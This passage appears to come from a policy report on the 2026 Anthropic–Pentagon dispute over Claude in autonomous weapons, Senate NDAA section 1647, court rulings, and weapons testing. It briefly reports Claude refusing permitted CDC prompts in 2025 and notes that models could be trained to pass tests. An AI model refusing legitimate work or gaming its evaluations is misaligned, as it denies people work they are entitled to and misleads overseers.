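Fortune (2026) pointed out on the day of the deadline that the two sides may also have meant different things by "autonomous". The Pentagon had sent compromise wording the night before Amodei's refusal. Anthropic's spokesperson complained that it came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. For the Pentagon, that freedom was the purpose of the clause. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law, and several bills in 2026 proposed such limits.

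Michael's roles show how few people inside the Pentagon would make the decision. He negotiated the contract and wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic, although the department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. His office also takes part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon built Claude into such a weapon, Michael, who had argued for using the model without Anthropic's limits, would be responsible for checking the plans and design.

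### The missile question

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Michael had tested Anthropic's position by asking whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile if one were heading for the United States. According to an unnamed defence official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and the two sides would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

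On 24 March, Michael gave a related account under oath that did not mention missiles. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. This was his basis for writing that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Both men had a stake in how the conversation was described, and no recording or transcript is public.

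If Michael's account is right, the offer would have been useless against a missile in its boost phase, because there would be no time to call the company. The Pentagon would need the company's answer when it designed the system.

The wording of the limit determines whether it would have barred such a defence. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The table applies his definition to three possible uses of Claude and compares that definition with the Pentagon's directive.

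| Use of Claude | Anthropic's limit | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes which interceptor should take which missile, and an officer approves each target | Allowed | Semi-autonomous |
| Selects drones for a base's gun, which fires by itself while a soldier can stop it | Probably allowed | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| Launches interceptors from orbit with nobody able to stop them in time | Barred by Amodei's definition | Autonomous, and needs senior review |

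So the limit would have allowed most defensive uses, including some that the directive classes as autonomous. The clearest conflict is over the orbital layer of Golden Dome, though even that may not count as the "lethal" autonomous warfare that the usage policy prohibited. A missile has nobody on board, but a mistaken shot at a crewed rocket would kill people.

A written exception for shooting down missiles and uncrewed drones would have removed most of this doubt. If Anthropic had really agreed to missile defence, it had little reason to refuse such an exception. The exception would not have solved the problem of reliability, because the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also believed they were firing at missiles.

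In practice, the hypothetical was about future command software, so the limit would take effect months or years before an attack, when a contractor's engineers decided whether to let Claude assign interceptors without approval.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published terms allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

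This clause rules out little, because an automatic gun that meets the directive would also meet the contract. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the policies in force when the parties signed it. If so, a later loosening of the directive would not loosen the contract.

OpenAI also relied on technical measures. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and not on devices such as drones. This restriction would make it hard to put them inside an interceptor that has to work without a radio link. It would be less of an obstacle to using them in command software in a data centre, which could assign a hundred interceptors at once.

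Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, and later apologised for the message. His criticism fits the contractual clause better than the technical measures, since Anthropic had no comparable measures on the Pentagon's systems.

Less is public about other suppliers' terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work in February, and Hegseth told Amodei that none of the other suppliers had raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's strategy requires the lawful-use wording in every new AI contract, so a supplier that wants an additional limit now has to negotiate against that requirement.

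### Can a contract enforce the answer?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's limit as "purely contractual". Once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see what users ask it, change how it behaves or shut it down. The military version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If the Pentagon had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have found out only from a contractor, a leak or the department itself.

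This greatly weakens the claim of a veto. If officers had needed Claude during a missile attack, they could have used it and left any legal dispute until afterwards. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable the model in the middle of an operation, but the government could not explain how Anthropic would do this and later dropped that warning.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who sat with Rao, asked why Anthropic had not built the prohibition into the model. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this was not currently possible, according to Courthouse News. One difficulty is that the same request can be allowed or prohibited, depending on how the answer is used. A request to rank ten radar tracks by threat, for example, does not reliably show whether the list will go to an officer or directly to a launcher.

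Anthropic could train a model to refuse anything close to targeting, but the model would then refuse permitted work too. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude similarly rejected some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The episode gives the Pentagon a fair reason for concern, because a refusal during an attack could do far more harm, even if nobody at the supplier intended it.

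A supplier that runs the model itself, as OpenAI said it would, can better enforce its terms. But a supplier that can detect and block prohibited uses can also interrupt a military operation, which the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might do. A contract can reduce this conflict by specifying in advance which uses the supplier may block and who must approve a block, but it can't guarantee the military no interference if the supplier is to have effective control.

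Even an unenforceable limit has some effect during design, when there is time to argue. Contractors' lawyers read the terms before their engineers build anything, and an employee who reports a breach can cite them.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin heard the case about the older law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a military system. She provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March 2026 and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given the company no chance to respond, and applied a law against covert sabotage to a company that had stated its terms openly. Michael's email about being "very close" counted against the government, since the Pentagon would be unlikely to want a contract with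 a company it expected to sabotage its systems.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend that designation, citing the "active military conflict" of the time, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented.

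Lin thought the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to punish its speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the company's refusal of the contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The second reading matters more for other suppliers because, if refusing a term can justify the label, a company that wants to keep a limit on weapons risks losing more than that contract.

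On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it because the court had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

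At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law was therefore still in force, and the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is fit to select targets. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still decline to buy Claude and use another company's model in the same weapon.

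## The Senate's 2026 rules and the office that would test against them

Unlike a supplier's contract or the Pentagon's own directive, an act of Congress can set limits on autonomous weapons that a defense secretary cannot change alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote such limits into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. This was the committee's first attempt to regulate this area, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

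Most of the rules are in section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the wording largely to a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. Other parts come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the committee approved the whole $1.14 trillion bill 18 to 9. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran.

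The committee also wants the military to use much more AI. Section 1647 begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. Other sections would add more AI models to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed", and create a command for robotic systems.

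The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with the Senate committee's text. The House version separately ordered updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* (Inside Unmanned Systems). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), which both chambers still had to pass. Provisions often change or disappear in these negotiations, so the June wording is good evidence of what the Senate committee wanted but not of what will become law.

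### Old rules and new ones

| | Directive 3000.09 | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", undefined | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision and stopping | Clear controls and a way to switch functions off | Operators can supervise, and can intervene at every stage, if the design suits it |
| Manual control | Not specified | A fail-safe for when the system is jammed, deceived or degraded, if the design suits it |
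| Records | Not specified | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an adaptive opponent | Much the same, with the testing director responsible for every covered weapon |
| Senior review | Three officials, before development and before fielding | One official, who consults another, at both stages |
| Failures and near misses | No central repository | A central repository |
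| Nuclear weapons | No ban on AI launch decisions | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one |

"Ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator can understand the situation the weapon is working in, supervise and stop the weapon, and make sure it complies with the law. The definition also includes the condition "appropriate given system design", which makes the standard much weaker. If engineers build an interceptor too fast for anyone to stop, they can argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. The committee could have required them to justify the design first.

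Section 1647 also sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to life if they fail. Level 1 covers those that would pose little or no risk, and Level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate to high risk. The levels determine how fully the testing rules apply. They don't define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the directive leaves open, because they don't specify what a person must do before a Level 2 weapon fires.

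The clause that Bloomberg Law's headline describes as a ban on killer robots prohibits lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon that fires without anyone's approval can still be legal under it. Section 1647 is weaker than O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's description of Kelly's provision, which they write would prevent the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain".

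The nuclear ban is clearer but narrow. It covers only "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", so software could still detect an attack, recommend a response or help choose targets. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association. A president who ordered a launch because of a false computer warning would not break the rule. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also made the final decision, relying on a wrong label.

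The training rules respond more directly to Patriot. Operators would have to prove regularly that they can identify targets and assess threats by hand, and could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. Section 1649 requires a study of whether people lose skills when they rely on AI. Researchers would measure people's performance before they start using AI, while they use it and after it is taken away, and then how long their performance takes to recover. This would test Hawley's argument that automation calls for more training.

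### Who approves a weapon?

Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would bar the military from fielding a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision until the Pentagon's director of operational testing certified it. Before certification, an independent red team would try to jam and deceive the weapon. Testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. The director would also have to publish testing standards, including reliability benchmarks, within 18 months.

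The committee kept Kelly's design rules almost word for word but gave the reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, or to someone else chosen by the secretary. That official would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive requires three officials, including the under secretary for policy, to agree at each stage. The committee's version would remove some of the existing review's checks, although the Arms Control Association describes the proposal as codifying that review.

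The choice of official is awkward too. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the Barrier Removal Board, which exists to speed up the adoption of AI, and would also decide whether a weapon should be held back.

Still, putting the rules into law would be an improvement, because the board can waive the directive but could not waive a statute. Approvals would also expire after three years, whereas the directive sets no expiry date.

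Two clauses reduce these benefits. The first extends an approval to any "substantially similar variant", so a developer who retrained a model every month could field 36 versions under one approval if nobody considered the changes substantial. Under the second, the section cannot be read as preventing rapid deployment in a national security crisis, conflict or war. The United States fought Iran in 2026, so a secretary could have relied on that clause immediately. The directive's waiver for urgent need at least leaves the directive's testing rules in force.

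### The exemption for defences

The committee exempted most automated defences from these rules. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive uses similar words, but only for local defence of bases, ships, aircraft and vehicles with people in them. Section 1647 omits the word "local" and the requirement that people be inside what is being defended.

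An automatic gun at an unstaffed depot, which needs senior review under the directive, would therefore be exempt. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors might also be exempt, although they don't seem to fit any of the directive's exemptions. An intercontinental missile is materiel and arrives quickly, so the exemption would depend on whether the system counts as operator-supervised. The section describes operator-supervised systems only as designed to let operators override them, and doesn't specify how much time the operators must have.

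Section 1647's exemption would also cover more requirements than the directive's. Under the directive, exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still pass tests and allow appropriate human judgment. Section 1647 exempts them from its requirements on judgment, supervision, records and training. Its testing requirement doesn't cover them either, because it applies only to systems under the policy from which they are exempt. The directive would still apply to them, but the secretary could rewrite it.

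Some exemption is reasonable because a ship cannot wait for a new review while missiles are coming at it. Kelly dealt with this by stating that his bill did not prohibit supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats. That wording would have protected Phalanx without exempting it from the requirements for record-keeping and operator training. The committee could have done the same, because neither requirement delays firing.

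The rules are also unclear about weapons that look for a type of target. The directive lets an operator select a particular group of aircraft for a semi-autonomous weapon to attack, but not a type of aircraft. Under section 1647, a weapon is not autonomous merely because its terminal guidance, which steers it at the end of its flight, finds a "target class" that a person chose before launch. An interceptor drone sent to hit any Shahed might therefore fall outside the rules, but the section's list of exemptions covers terminal guidance only when a person has designated an individual target.

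The rules have a similar problem with command software. The section applies to AI that helps to validate a target, decide whether to attack it or calculate how to do so. CSIS had asked for this kind of extension. But the exemptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a developer could argue that this covers software for assigning interceptors.

### A record of near misses

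The proposed incident repository could do more for air defence than the rules on design, because the exemption does not apply to the repository. The Pentagon would have to record malfunctions, unexpected behaviour, problems between operators and machines, and cases in which a system selected the wrong target but did not fire. The repository is modelled on aviation reporting, in which pilots and controllers report close calls so that others can learn from them.

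Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose an air defence misidentifies 40 friendly aircraft a year and operators stop all but two of the shots. If an update doubles the error rate, the number of wrongful shots will rise to about four. But a system that averages two a year will, by chance, have four or more in about one year in seven, so investigators could easily miss the change. A rise in misidentifications from 40 to 80 would be unmistakable.

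Reports from several crews, collected in the repository, might have revealed the fleet-wide fault in identification friend or foe (IFF) systems before the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024.

However, people can report only the errors they notice. In 2003, the destruction of a Tornado showed the Patriot crew that it had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. A crew that holds fire and watches a track disappear may never find out what the object was. Testers could find some of these errors by comparing the recorded tracks with flight plans.

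Section 1647 also leaves unclear which defences its reporting requirement would cover. It applies to "lethal autonomous weapon systems" but doesn't define "lethal". A manufacturer might argue that a gun meant only to shoot down drones is not lethal. The same reasoning would exclude a Patriot battery assigned to stop missiles, even though Patriot missiles killed three airmen.

### The office that would do the testing

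Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The president appoints its civilian director, whom the Senate must confirm. The director reports to Congress and to the defense secretary, and no one reviews the findings before they reach the secretary. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether its tests were adequate and whether it works in combat conditions.

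The director cannot stop production with a bad report. The office's power comes from reporting problems to people who can stop production, above all those in Congress who control the money. This is weaker than the power to certify weapons, which Kelly proposed, but the office's reviews are more independent than those of an official responsible for developing the weapons.

Section 1647 would make the director responsible for ensuring that covered weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This duty would apply however the Pentagon bought the weapon and whether or not the office already oversaw it. This wider reach would be useful for cheap drones and software, which the services often buy outside the major programmes that the office was created to oversee. The word "ensure" also restores the stricter standard of the 2012 directive, though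 neither the section nor the directive sets a maximum error rate.

In December 2024 the office had already issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Trials with ordinary crews are especially valuable for these systems, because people and software can each pass their own tests and still fail when they work together.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. It then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Arms Control Association reports.

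The complaint about duplication has some basis. Each service has its own operational testers, who run most of the trials, while the director's staff approve the plans and assess the results. If both groups examine the same data and reach the same conclusion, the second assessment may seem a waste of time. A delay of several months could also lead to deaths at an outpost under attack.

But the second assessment is useful mainly when the two groups disagree, and a service that wants a weapon has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. J. Michael Gilmore, who directed the office from 2009 to 2017, argued that programmes run late mostly because tests uncover faults, and that testing itself causes little of the delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined such complaints in 2015 and found few serious disputes and limited effects on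 cost and schedule. Those findings concern traditional programmes, so they are weaker evidence about software that changes every month. Reed, whose bill supplied much of section 1647, called the 2025 cuts reckless and damaging.

The new duties would be difficult for so small an office. If only 20 covered weapons received monthly software updates, the director would have 240 updates a year to consider, or about five for each of the 46 staff, who would also have to assess ships, aircraft and everything else the Pentagon buys. Section 1647 allows a designee to consider the updates, so the director could leave most of them to the services, but that would give up much of the independence that makes the office useful.

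The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the final bill released in December, includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Additional senior posts would not by themselves replace the staff who design trials and analyse the data.

### Can people check the machine in time?

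On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were warning about military targeting, where software proposes what to attack and people approve it. Approval is a weak safeguard if the people giving it don't have time to check whether the proposal is right.

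A missile strike on the first day of the war with Iran shows what a real check would have involved. It hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, as summarised by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, blames old data in Maven, the military's targeting software. Baker wrote that people had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

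If he is right, an officer who checked the target against the same database would not have caught the mistake. The officer would have needed a separate source, such as a recent satellite image, and time to study it. If that took ten minutes per target, checking a thousand targets would take 167 hours, which 21 people could do in an eight-hour shift. The extra staff would be a considerable expense, but one that a military with the budget for a thousand missiles could cover.

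The witnesses' warning therefore need not hold for planned attacks on buildings, because commanders can hire more people to check targets or strike fewer of them. Air defence is different because the attacker sets the pace. A second officer can help to divide up a group of drones but cannot delay a missile. An independent check that takes ten minutes is too slow for either.

### The provisions applied to a base gun

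The automatic gun from the earlier examples defends a base while a soldier watches. Twenty drones approach together, leaving 22 seconds for human decisions. For illustration, the gun is assumed to need one second for each drone. Section 1647 would exempt the gun from most of its rules, but the Pentagon could apply them anyway.

| Requirement | Can the gun meet it? | Time it takes during the attack |
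|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Yes | None |
| A means of stopping the gun | Yes, with a button | None, unless the gun pauses first |
| Manual control as a fail-safe | Yes, but of little use against twenty drones | Perhaps 5 seconds per drone |
| Information on status and logic | Partly, since a neural network may give only a label and a score | Whatever the soldier spends reading |
| Records of target selection | Yes | None |
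| Realistic testing | Yes, before deployment | None |

A stop button adds no delay, but the soldier might not press it until the gun has hit a friendly aircraft. A pause before the first shot would give the soldier a chance to prevent that. The gun needs 20 of the 22 seconds to fire at all the drones, so the pause can last at most two seconds. Each additional second would let roughly one more drone come too close. Two seconds may be enough to notice that a helicopter is landing, but not to inspect twenty targets.

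Manual control would be a poor substitute during this attack. At five seconds per drone, the soldier would deal with only four of the twenty. Manual control would be much more useful against a single drone, or for stopping the gun from firing when jamming has made its data unreliable.

Records would need little storage. Forty seconds of video at 10 megabits per second takes up 50 megabytes, and radar tracks, software settings and the soldier's actions take up less. Investigators could use these records to establish whether the gun misidentified a target, the soldier ignored a warning, or both.

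Testing takes the most time, but it all happens before the gun goes into service. To show that the gun wrongly fires at fewer than one in 10,000 friendly flights, testers need to observe about 30,000 of those flights without an error. They could do this without live fire by disconnecting the gun, running its sensors and software, and recording when it would have fired. At the US base in the earlier example, which has 50,000 friendly flights a year, this would take about seven months.

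About 4,100 flights would pass in the 30 days that Hegseth's memo allows for an approval. Zero errors across those flights would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 1,400, which could still mean 36 wrongful shots a year.

The recordings would also shorten later tests. After an update, engineers could run the new software on the stored flights in hours or days instead of another seven months. They would have to keep some recordings away from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to pass the test. They would also need fresh trials against people trying to deceive the gun, because ordinary traffic contains few such attempts.
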